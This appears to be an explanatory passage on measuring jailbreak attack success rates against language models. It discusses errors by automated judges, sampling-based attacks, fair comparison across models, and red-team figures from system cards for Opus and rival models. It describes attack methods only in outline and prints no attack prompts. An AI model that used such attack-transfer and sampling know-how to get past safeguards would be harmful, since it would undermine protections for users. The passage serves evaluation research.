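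*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected several attacks' success rates for judge precision. In one comparison, the method that had looked best, which works by sampling many times, had the lowest success rate after the correction. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per prompt before counting a success. If half of all flagged replies are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, one flagged reply gives a 50% chance that the attack succeeded on that prompt, and five give 97%. But a judge that misclassifies one reply to a prompt will often misclassify similar replies in the same way, so five flags are weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

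*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Two people graded 400 replies that an automated judge had flagged, including cases where the judge had flagged only one of the k replies to a prompt. After correction, rates based on many samples were often less inflated than rates based on one greedy reply, because most prompts counted as broken had several harmful replies among the k. The two results are compatible because false alarms dominate when true successes are rare or the evaluator stops at the first flag, but matter much less when many of a prompt's replies are harmful. People would settle most of the doubtful cases by reading the flagged replies to prompts with only one or two flags.

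### When two success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates may differ because of the models, or because of the prompts, the number of attempts or the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) lists what a fair comparison needs. The evaluator has to define what quantity each rate estimates. The prompts must be ones where complying would be harmful, because otherwise the judge scores a helpful, innocent answer as unsafe. The evaluator should also report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

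The last requirement is easy to overlook when everyone uses the same judge. Suppose two models each give harmful replies 5% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of those. One model refuses in a single sentence, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless replies. The other discusses the topic safely at length, and the judge wrongly flags 10%. The observed rates are 5.5% and 14%, although the true rate is 5% for both models.

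Benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT fix one judge to make results more comparable. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines a problem this leaves open. Papers apply different criteria for what is harmful, and people may judge the same content differently across languages and cultures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier work that concluded that evaluations rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison.

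Even figures from one company's system cards need to be compared with care. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with thinking had a success rate of 0% after 200 computer-use attempts, and the rate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 78.6%. Opus 4.6 was not necessarily less robust, because Anthropic had said after the 0% result that it would develop stronger attacks. In the coding test for Opus 5, Shade learned its attacks on an earlier set of models and then used them on the newer ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, part of the fall from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 may come from attacks that fit Opus 4.8 better.

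The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is sounder in one respect, since both models faced the same collection of attacks. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference would tend to favor the competitors. The collection contains only attacks that transferred well between models, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models in the competition that produced them. Anthropic warns that Gemini's score is not directly comparable with the rest, since some of the attacks may be in the collection because they worked on Gemini.
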